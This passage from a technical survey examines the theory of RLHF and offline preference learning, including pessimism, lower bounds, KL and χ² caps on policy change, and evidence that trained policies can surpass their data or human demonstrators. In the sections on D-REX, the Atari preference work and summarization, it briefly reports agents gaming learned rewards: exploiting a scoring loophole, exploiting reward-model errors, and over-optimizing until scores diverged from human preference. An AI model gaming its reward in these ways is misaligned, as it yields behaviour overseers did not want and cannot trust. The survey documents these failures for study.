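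Optimism is even less suitable for a language model, whose data are not spread at random. Nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense that the reference policy almost never produces, so an optimistic rule would have a huge number of bad, unobserved responses to choose from. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* adds that optimism works well when a learner can try an uncertain action and then correct its estimate, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. These are good reasons to prefer pessimism to optimism as a default, but they don't show that pessimism finds the best response when that response is rare. In the simulations, pessimism did worse than optimism in that case.

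### No method is best on every problem

Because the rules do well on different problems, an ideal method would adapt, doing nearly as well on every problem as the best method for that problem. To define this precisely, Xiao and colleagues consider only methods whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum, which excludes rules such as "always pick option 1". The benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret that any of these methods achieves on it. An *instance-optimal* method would stay within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem.

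They prove that no such method exists, even with two options and normally distributed noise. The proof uses two mirror-image problems. In an example with 50 observations of each option, the options are worth 1 and 0 in the first problem and 0 and 1 in the second. The greedy rule picks the worse option about 3 times in 10 million in both. A biased rule that picks option 1 unless option 2's average is at least 0.2 higher errs about once in a billion times in the first problem, but about 3 times in 100,000 in the second. The opposite bias reverses these rates. The biased rules' worst-case regret over all problems is only about three times the greedy rule's, so they can remain in the comparison.

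By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no method has a lower error rate than the greedy rule in both problems, so every method is at least about 290 times worse than the benchmark on one of them. This ratio grows exponentially with the square root of the number of observations.

Xiao and colleagues say the result shows that any method which is optimal in one environment suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" in another. The ratio between the two regrets can be arbitrarily large, but both regrets in the proof are tiny. A developer would hardly care whether a policy fails once or 300 times in a billion. Cases where only the good options or only the bad ones have many observations matter more in practice, because there the choice of rule can make the result worse by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

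They also found a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by the error a good estimator would have in predicting the best option's value, even with the best option already identified. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio grows without limit on some sequences of datasets, even after allowing for the logarithmic factor.

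Pessimism is optimal by this criterion, which gives most weight to problems where the data reveal how good the best option is. If T is worth 0.4, S is the best option and its value is easy to predict, so the greedy rule's average loss of 0.08 is about a hundred times the typical error in S's average. If T is worth 0.8, its value is hard to predict from one observation, so the pessimistic rule's loss of 0.2 counts much less. The criterion suits a developer who needs a certificate, but it gives little weight to finding rare, excellent responses.

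### Lower bounds for human comparisons

The results above assume that the developer observes rewards. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for comparisons. The learner receives n pairs of responses, drawn from the reference policy and labelled according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Its target is π*, the policy that maximizes true reward minus a KL penalty. There are d possible responses. In the hardest cases the target is close to uniform, while the reference policy gives one response nearly all the time. For every method, some target in this set satisfies

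average KL(π*‖π̂) ≥ c · min(C/n, 1/d²)

Here C measures coverage through the features of the responses. In this construction it is roughly e^R, where R limits how far apart the parameters of the reference and target policies can be. When R is 7, reaching a given small error takes about 1,100 times as many comparisons as when C = 1. Kim and colleagues note that an existing offline method attains essentially this rate, so better analysis cannot remove the dependence on coverage.

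The bound never exceeds order 1/d², which is 0.01 with ten responses, so it shows how slowly the remaining error falls but doesn't establish that much reward is lost. The bound applies only to methods that learn from pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces C. A method that samples new pairs from the policy as it improves can avoid the bound, as Kim and colleagues' on-policy method does.

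An older construction, credited to Foster and colleagues (2025) and Xie and colleagues (2025), also covers learners who collect new data. It has two responses, A and B, and the reference policy almost never gives B, the better one. Suppose B's reward is 1 higher than A's, the KL penalty has strength 0.1, and the reference policy gives B about once in 22,000 tries. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of B by e^10, or about 22,000, so it gives A and B equally often. But a learner has to draw about 22,000 responses from the reference policy, on average, before B appears. With 1,000 pairs of responses, there is a 91% chance that B never appears, and the data would then be the same if B were worse than A.

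Collecting new comparisons doesn't help if the new responses come from the policy being trained. That policy starts at the reference policy and gets no signal to make B more likely until someone has compared B with A. The number of samples needed is roughly the coverage coefficient of the target policy, which can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

The hard part of this construction is finding B. As in Huang and colleagues' four-response example, anyone who already knew about B could use a few dozen labels to show whether it is better. But a language model can produce an enormous number of strings, and the better response might be only one of them, so it usually can't be known in advance. Another source of candidate responses, such as a stronger model or a search procedure, would change the problem, and the theorem would no longer apply.

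### Whether pessimism is necessary

Recent work has found settings where a greedy method has guarantees similar to those of a pessimistic one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty and no pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β, the trained policy can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also fairly accurate on the trained policy's responses, which pessimism would otherwise have to ensure.

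Their method comes within ε of the best value of reward minus penalty once the number of comparisons reaches

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The requirement grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in standard guarantees without the KL penalty. But the factor multiplying C is about 120 when β is 1, about 1.8 million when β is 0.2, and about 79 billion when β is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the penalty is strong, and at β = 1 no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely. Wu and colleagues' experiments compare greedy sampling with optimism in online learning, so they do not test whether pessimism helps on a fixed dataset.

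Ji and colleagues show how much pessimism helps under the same kind of penalty, in a simpler setting where the learner observes rewards. With S prompts and A responses, the shortfall of their pessimistic method is of order SAC/(βn) when the penalty is strong and √(SAC/n) when it is weak. Both rates match the paper's lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. C is the best policy's coverage coefficient, defined by the largest ratio. It can be as large as e^(1/β) but may be far smaller, in which case the pessimistic method has a smaller shortfall. The exponential factor for greedy sampling comes from an upper bound, so a sharper analysis might reduce it.

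It is less clear whether pessimism is needed in other settings. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains sharp guarantees without it for two-player games with a KL penalty. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether multi-step decisions need pessimism at large temperatures, which usually mean a strong penalty.

Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, reaches a stronger conclusion by judging a method on its average result rather than its result on the worst problem. The average is over problems drawn from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of true rewards was before anyone saw the data. After seeing the data, a Bayesian learner can calculate each option's expected reward. Picking the option with the highest expected reward gives the best average result by definition, so subtracting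 a penalty for uncertainty can only lower the average or leave it unchanged.

This greedy rule differs from one that uses only the raw estimates, because the prior pulls estimates of poorly measured options towards what the learner expected. In the earlier example with 14 votes out of 20 for B, the raw estimate of B's lead was 0.85. If the prior for that lead is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected lead is about 0.68 and the learner picks B. If rare responses are usually worse, so that the prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected lead is about −0.05 and the learner makes the cautious choice, A, without using a pessimistic rule.

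The conclusion depends on the prior being correct, which Aouali lists as a limitation. In Aouali's simulation, the greedy rule did better on average than the pessimistic one. But the simulation drew its problems from a prior, so it illustrates the theorem without testing this assumption. For a language model, the prior would have to specify how often a response that the reference policy almost never gives is better than its usual ones. An error there affects the responses that the comparisons contain the least information about.

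Liu and colleagues show that in problems with several steps, even good coverage of the best policy may not be enough. Their learner first chooses between two actions, one of which has an average reward Δ higher than the other. The better action leads to a group of states where z, a final action that appears in the data, gives a reward of 1. The worse action leads to a group where z gives 0. Two other final actions, x and y, never appear in the data. After the worse first action, one of them would give 1 and the other −2.

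The best policy takes the better first action and then z, and its coverage coefficient is only 2. The learner is also given four candidate value functions, one of which is the true one. But to identify the better first action, it must either measure the small difference Δ or find the same intermediate state in two different parts of the data. With Δ = 0.001, 100 million states in each group and 1,000 samples of each kind of step, the bounds imply that every method falls short of the best policy's return of about 1.5 by at least 0.4 on average.

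This result also rules out a guarantee against every well-covered comparator, unless the learner has further information, because such a guarantee would include the best policy. The result relies on several steps and a large number of intermediate states, so it does not contradict the theorems for choosing a single response to a prompt.

The same construction contains two worlds with identical data, which differ only in whether x or y is the harmful action. After the wrong first action, choosing blindly between x and y earns −0.5 on average, so taking z, which earns 0, is better. If the harmful action earned −0.5 instead of −2, a blind choice would earn 0.25 on average and z would be worse. The data would be the same in both versions, so whether caution is better depends on how bad the harmful action is as well as on the coverage.

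### What a worst case implies about one real problem

A minimax bound describes the worst case among possible worlds, but it is not evidence that a developer is in a hard one. In the example with 20 comparisons, the pessimistic rule is right 99.8% of the time if A is better and 13% of the time if B is. The 13% is the rule's worst case, and it applies to the developer only if B is better.

The lower bound limits performance as well as what can be proved, since in at least one world the method's average value falls short of the best policy's. This shortfall is relative to the best policy, not to the reference policy or human ability. If B is better, the greedy rule's policy is worth on average 0.33 more than always answering A and 0.08 less than the best policy. The reference policy, which gives B 1% of the time, is worth only 0.004 more than always answering A. The learned policy can therefore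 be far better than the one that produced the data while still satisfying the lower bound.

The bound is more restrictive for a developer who wants to promise a result in advance. If they consider the two worlds equally likely, they should expect to lose at least 0.075 on average with any method. The bound no longer applies if they can rule out one of the worlds, which makes the problem easier. They might do so with new comparisons or with knowledge of how rewards generalize, as when Zhu and colleagues' linear features let a developer infer the value of a response that nobody has judged. Before treating a minimax bound as an obstacle, a developer should check that the second world is consistent with everything they know, not only with the comparisons.

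## Exact results show caps that regularized training does impose

The ceiling reading is right about one part of these methods, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A fixed penalty would limit the trained policy even if the developer knew every true reward. This limit comes from the training objective, so it would exist even if nobody had proved a suboptimality bound.

### How much likelier a response can become

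Take one prompt, and let z(a) be the ratio of response a's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. As in DPO and χPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength β has a fixed relation between rewards and ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. Comparing two responses a and b removes the constant:

KL penalty: β · [log z(a) − log z(b)] = r(a) − r(b)

χPO's mixed penalty: β · [z(a) + log z(a) − z(b) − log z(b)] = r(a) − r(b)

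The ratios average to 1 over the reference policy's responses, so at least one response b has z(b) ≤ 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the right-hand side is at most R. Under the KL penalty this gives log z(a) ≤ R/β, so

z(a) ≤ exp(R/β)

Under the mixed penalty, z(b) + log z(b) is at most 1, so z(a) + log z(a) ≤ 1 + R/β. If a has become likelier, its logarithm is positive, and dropping it gives

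z(a) ≤ 1 + R/β

Huang and colleagues state both of these density-ratio caps up to constant factors. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the mixed penalty limits a response to 11 times its probability under the reference policy (8.8 times if we keep the logarithm), compared with about 22,000 times for the KL penalty.

Suppose that outputs better than any person's have a total probability of 1% under the reference policy. The cap applies to each of them and therefore to the whole group, so the mixed penalty can raise their share to at most 11%. The KL cap sets no limit here, because 22,000 times 1% is far more than 100%. The table gives the group's exact share under the best policy if these outputs have reward 1 and all others have reward 0:

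| β | Mixed cap | Group's share, mixed penalty | KL cap | Group's share, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 8.7% | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 93% | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | over 99.99% |

These shares assume the largest possible reward gap. If the other outputs have reward 0.8, the shares at β = 0.1 fall to 2.2% and 6.9%. Even a remarkable answer gets only a slight boost if people find it little better than the usual ones.

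The mixed cap also limits the policy's value. When true rewards are never negative, J(π) ≤ (1 + R/β) · J(π_ref). This capability ceiling holds even if the fitted reward is wrong, as long as the fitted reward also stays between 0 and R. It matters only when good outputs are rare. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, training can raise a reference policy's value from 0.01 to at most 0.11, but if the reference value is 0.5, the bound is 5.5, which is above the maximum reward.

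The mixed penalty limits increases in a response's probability much more than decreases. Under either penalty, the best policy can make a response up to exp(R/β) times rarer. If 1% of the reference policy's outputs have reward 0 and the rest have reward 1, the mixed penalty at β = 0.1 makes the bad outputs about 7,900 times rarer. At the same β, it cannot make a rare good output even 9 times as likely.

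Huang and colleagues' four-response example shows why a developer might accept this cap, which limits the harm from a wrong guess but also removes nearly all the benefit of a right one. If none of 10,000 comparisons includes a₁ or a₂, the fitted reward may happen to favour a₂. With β = 0.01, the mixed penalty then gives a₂ a probability of only 0.24% and nearly all the rest to the safe response a₀. The policy is worth 0.501 if a₂ is the good response and 0.499 if it is the bad one. A KL penalty of the same strength puts almost all the probability on a₂, so the policy is worth about 1 if a₂ is good and about 0 if it is bad.

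### What loosens the cap

The mixed cap depends on β, and the default β that Huang and colleagues recommend shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times the data, β falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the cap rises from 11 to 101. As the table shows, the group that began at 1% can then reach 93%.

The exact formula for β is not useful at the scale of real models. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100,000 comparisons, the earlier calculation gave a value of about 13,000 for ε, the recommended β. The cap would then be about 1.0001, and training would change almost nothing. Developers choose much smaller values by trial and error. Huang and colleagues use 0.05 and 0.005 in their experiments, which would give caps of 21 and 201 if R were 1, though they point out that R is unknown in practice.

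The derivation does not involve what people can write. People do influence R, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the range of rewards reflects how consistently they choose between answers. But that consistency depends on how they judge answers, not on whether they could produce them.

A developer can also make the trained policy the new reference policy and train again. The caps multiply, so two rounds at β = 0.1 allow a factor of up to 121. In the example with reward 1 for the group and 0 for everything else, the group's share goes from 1% to 8.7% and then to about 65%. Under a KL penalty, two rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/2. But if the developer keeps the same fitted reward, repeating the training weakens the protection against errors in that reward, just as a smaller β would.

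### How much reward a given divergence can buy

A different result limits the average gain in reward for any policy, whatever method produced it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, assumes that rewards under the reference policy are *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, if r is a response's reward and m is the reference policy's average reward, the average of exp(λ(r − m)) over that policy's responses is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

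A standard inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan bound, says that for any λ above zero,

λ · [average reward of π − m] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log(average of exp(λ(r − m)) under π_ref)

The last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2·KL)/σ, gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

If rewards are exactly normal with variance σ², KL-regularized training reaches this limit. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²).

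Mroueh says that this "information theoretic barrier can not be broken with a better algorithm". That is correct for a fixed KL divergence and reference policy. But a developer can double the limit by allowing four times the divergence, or get a larger σ by starting from a reference policy with more varied answers.

*Best-of-n sampling* gives a concrete case. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any further training. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward, and let u be the fraction that a response beats. If there are no ties, the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

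KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties can make the divergence smaller, but Mroueh proves that this expression is still an upper limit under mild conditions. Substituting this expression into the bound gives the limits below. The third column shows the actual average gain when rewards are normally distributed.

| n | Limit on gain | Gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9σ | 1.8σ |
| 1,000 | 3.4σ | 3.2σ |
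| 1,000,000 | 5.1σ | 4.9σ |

Going from a thousand samples to a million adds less than 2σ. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n also caps the density ratio at n. With n = 16, it raises the probability of a top-scoring group from 1% to about 15%. Mroueh's bound on the χ² divergence also implies that the coverage coefficient is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

The inequality holds for any score, so it covers the true reward if the true reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, but developers usually know only how the fitted reward is distributed. If the fitted reward is within e of the true reward everywhere, Mroueh shows that the limit on the true gain from best-of-n rises by less than 2e. For KL-regularized training, Mroueh derives a limit with a subtracted term, which could explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. But the derivation assumes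 that the fitted reward's overestimation grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence, so it partly assumes the decline.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The √KL limit fails if extreme rewards are common enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The sub-Gaussian case is θ = 2, and values below 1 give heavy tails. They cite a result of Kwa and colleagues (2024) that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

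For example, let θ = 1/2, so a reference response has a reward above t with probability exp(−√t). The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 4.5. Suppose a policy draws 0.1% of its answers from those with rewards above 10,000 and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence is about 0.09, and its average reward rises by just over 10. A second policy does the same with 0.01% of its answers and rewards above a million. Its KL divergence is about 0.1, and its average reward rises by about 100. With the standard deviation as σ, the sub-Gaussian formula would cap the gain at about 2. KL weights the logarithm of each response's density ratio by the probability that the policy gives that response, so making some responses vastly more likely adds little to the KL divergence if the policy still rarely gives them.

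*Rényi divergences* of order above 1 give more weight to large ratios than KL does. For a single prompt, the order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C^π. It is about 86 for the first of those policies and 980 for the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain is at most of order D^(1/θ), where D is the Rényi divergence plus a constant. This limit is finite for heavy tails but looser than the √KL limit. With θ = 1/2, it grows with the square of the divergence.

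Best-of-n gains also stay finite and grow like (log n)^(1/θ). In the example with θ = 1/2, the average gain is about 2.5 standard deviations for n = 16 and 12 for n = 1,000, compared with sub-Gaussian limits of 1.9 and 3.4. If the true reward has such tails, the reference policy occasionally gives an extremely good answer, and training can gain a lot by making those answers more common. If the tails come from the reward model's errors, the extra gain is not a real improvement in the answers.

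Zhang and colleagues studied reward-model errors by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores and judging it with a stronger reward model. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. However, they used β = 1 for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi penalties were therefore stronger as well as different in form, and the comparison does not fully separate the effects of strength and form.

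### Zero probability, and pessimism without a cap

If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the best regularized policy does too, because giving it any positive probability would make both the KL and χ² penalties infinite. Weakening the penalty by lowering β towards zero only moves the policy towards the highest-scoring response among those with positive reference probability.

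Language models rarely assign an exact zero, since the usual output layer gives every token some probability, although sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens do create zeros. The practical question is whether a response is likely enough to be seen. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes possible responses from observable ones and notes that training can raise a negligible probability to an observable one without adding any response to the possible set. Suppose a correct answer has probability 1 in 100,000, which gives a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts. If it has reward 1, everything else has reward 0 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty produces it in about 18% of attempts. The best policy under the mixed penalty has only about a 9% chance of producing it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

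This makes it hard to tell from samples whether training has added an ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a disagreement about reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers. Some researchers find that the trained model stays within what the original model can sample, while others report that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. In one count it cites, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, at most 1% of problems on two mathematics benchmarks were solvable only by the trained model. But 1,024 attempts are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero.

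Pessimism itself does not require a density-ratio cap. Zhu and colleagues' method measures uncertainty through features rather than probability ratios, so it can put all the probability on a response that nobody has compared, such as a₄ in their four-response problem.

Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. One substitute they suggest is a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original one, and a KL penalty of this kind brings back a cap. So in practice a developer may face a cap because the ratios between the two policies' probabilities are easier to compute than the uncertainty about a neural network's reward.

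### From ideal policies to trained networks

The caps describe the exact best policy for an objective, which a trained network only approximates. This matters more for rare responses. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million under the mixed penalty with R = 1 and β = 0.1. Making it 100 times likelier breaks the cap of 11 but lowers the objective by less than 0.001, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum might leave it there. Raising the group in the earlier example from 1% to 30% would lower the objective by about 0.25, which training is much more likely to correct. The cap is therefore a fairly good guide to common kinds of output but a poor one to individual rare strings, including nonsense strings that a reward model might overrate.

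χPO has a further gap, because its training loss uses only the responses in the dataset. For all other responses, the theory assumes that differences in implied reward never exceed V_max, which gives a cap of 1 + V_max/β. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this assumption may be impractical, since it would mean checking every pair of responses for every policy the network could represent.

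The χPO experiments also replaced the term z in the objective with a power of z to make training more stable. The settings listed for most runs appear to correspond to z^(1/4), for which the same derivation gives a cap of (1 + R/β)⁴. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this cap is about 194,000 instead of 21. The experiments also clipped extreme values, which the derivation ignores. At the same β, χPO's policy stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO's in average KL divergence, as the theory would suggest. But the average can stay small while a few responses become vastly more likely, so this measurement does not show whether the trained networks stayed within any cap.

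## Policies that surpass the people and data they learned from

The data can cover a policy well even if that policy is better than any person. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's outputs are better than anything a person could write, and people can recognize that they are better. The policy that gives only those outputs, in the same relative proportions, has a coverage coefficient C of 100, like the policy that always answers B in the earlier two-response example. As in that example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to show which outputs people prefer.

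χPO's error bound scales as √(C/n) when the penalty is tuned to the comparator. A policy with C = 100 therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons as one with C = 1 to get the same bound. With the default penalty that Huang and colleagues recommend, it needs about 1,400 times as many. A small enough bound can guarantee better-than-human performance. If the rare outputs have reward 1 and the best human answers have reward 0.7, an error bound below 0.3 proves that the learned policy is better on average than the best people.

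The coefficient is higher if the good outputs are rarer, or if the policy always gives the same answer. If the good 1% consists of 1,000 equally likely outputs, a policy that always gives one of them has a coefficient of 100,000. But a policy can outperform people without always giving the same answer.

### Imitation can exceed the people imitated

The example assumes that a model trained largely to imitate people sometimes does better than all of them. This can happen because people make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that learns the average behaviour of several experts. With ordinary sampling, the model's average reward is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best expert. It can do so at low temperature, where it nearly always makes its most likely choice. If each expert plays the best move 60% of the time and spreads the other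 40% over many moves, the low-temperature model plays the best move almost every time.

The researchers tested this with chess models trained on games from the website Lichess. At low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both surpassed those players, reaching a rating of about 1500, measured over 300 games against a chess engine. Many people play better than that. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less diverse data. The models learned purely by imitation, without comparisons or pessimism.

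Lowering the temperature can change a policy much more over a whole sequence than over a single move. Suppose the original model gives the best move probability 0.6 in each of 40 positions. It plays all 40 best moves about once in 750 million tries. The low-temperature policy's coverage coefficient is about 1.7 for each move but about 750 million for the sequence. A theorem that treats the whole sequence as one response would give no useful guarantee for this policy, even though it plays better.

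### When a learner must beat its demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrator. The learner fits a reward function to the demonstrations and trains a policy π̂ on it. The condition is

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrations' average value, J(D), falls below that of the best policy, π*. On the right, e is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The fitted reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between π* and π̂ in the discounted total of any feature. The right side limits how far π̂ can fall short of π*, so π̂ must be better than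 the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short by more than that.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose the best policy reaches 100, e is 0.01 and ε_Φ is 3. The right side is then 5, so the learner is certain to beat a demonstrator with value 90. It may also beat one with value 96, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If e rises to 0.1, the right side becomes 23, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the learner beats even the first demonstrator.

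Human ability enters the condition only through how much room the demonstrator leaves for improvement. But the condition is hard to check, because the fitted reward has to be accurate in every state, including those that no demonstration reached, and ε_Φ involves a best policy that nobody has. Pessimistic theorems require less, since they need good coverage only of the chosen comparator.

Brown and colleagues also show that rankings help because many reward functions can explain one good demonstration, and each ranking rules some of them out. If each ranking were a random cut through the possible feature weights, seven would be enough to remove 99% of them, though Brown and colleagues note that such random cuts are not feasible in practice.

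Their method, D-REX, creates rankings without asking anyone. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. From these rankings it fits a reward function and trains a new policy on it. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs: one for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. These are some of the results:

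| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. The Q*bert score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of three training runs, as measured by the true reward. The experiment shows that a policy can surpass its data, but the demonstrator was not a person. Training used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no penalty for uncertainty.

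### Judging what people cannot perform

Researchers used human comparisons to train policies beyond human demonstrations before anyone applied RLHF to large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train behaviour that people could recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. Their best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. In each comparison, a person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

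A person could hardly have controlled the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but could easily see whether the robot had done one. These cases therefore fit the sense of "beyond human" in which people can still judge the result. But the researchers assessed them from videos and did not compare them with human attempts.

Christiano and colleagues did not train pessimistically. They averaged several reward models and used the disagreement between them to choose which clips to show people, not to lower the reward. They also collected comparisons throughout training. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning, results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The backflip therefore shows what human comparisons can teach when people keep judging new behaviour, and is weaker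 evidence about what a fixed dataset can teach.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on nine Atari games using demonstrations and preference comparisons, without letting it learn from the game's score. The agent beat an imitation baseline in seven games and reached strictly superhuman scores in two. It maximized the predicted reward without a pessimistic penalty, and they also report cases where it exploited errors in that reward.

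The models of Stiennon and colleagues had a lower standard to beat, which was Reddit users' own summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those of the users 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries won 43% of the time. Training on comparisons thus took the smaller model past the human summaries. The imitator already won fairly often, so beating the users probably didn't require very rare outputs.

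This training used a KL penalty but no penalty for uncertainty, and it was prone to overoptimization. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### Learning from two weak answers

In the summarization work, some of the compared answers may have been very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether a model can improve when both answers in a pair are weak. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model using DPO on pairs of answers from two smaller models, always marking the larger one's answer as better. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, with each smaller model's own score in brackets:

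| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |

The third pair is the most striking because the model that learned from the preferred answers scored 11.4 points above their source. In a separate test, learning to copy the preferred answers of weaker models lowered another 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using the same answers in pairs for DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

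A comparison between two answers shows a direction of improvement, and a policy trained on it can move further in that direction than either answer. Geng and colleagues showed this with a model that normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. After training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. This was a success by the stated measure, the number of headings, but few readers would want such a response, and the comparisons contained no information about where to stop.

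They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. The student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher, which moves its weights towards the better teacher's and away from the worse one's. This direction points partly towards the correct weights, even if both teachers are poor. With many features, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so the student improves with high probability if training stops early enough.

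In this setting, a student that is right 80% of the time can learn from teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time. But if all three models' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises by at most about 0.1 percentage points, then falls towards 55% with further training. The gain is larger if the teachers make the same mistakes, because these cancel out in the difference between the teachers' outputs. Neither the theorem nor the experiments used pessimism, and they concern whether a model can surpass its data, not whether it can surpass people.

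### Labels from a weaker supervisor

None of these results shows what happens when the judge is often wrong. *Weak-to-strong* experiments study this by using a small model in place of the human judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

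PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 25%.

On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered was about 25%, and it rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

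Results were worse for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first to predict the text of the compared responses, without their labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping training at the best moment gave 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

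These experiments can stand in for performance that people cannot judge, because the student is sometimes right where its supervisor is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because correct labels existed. The student's pretraining text also contained human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made the gains easier to achieve. Burns and colleagues did not use pessimism or train a policy on the resulting reward models.

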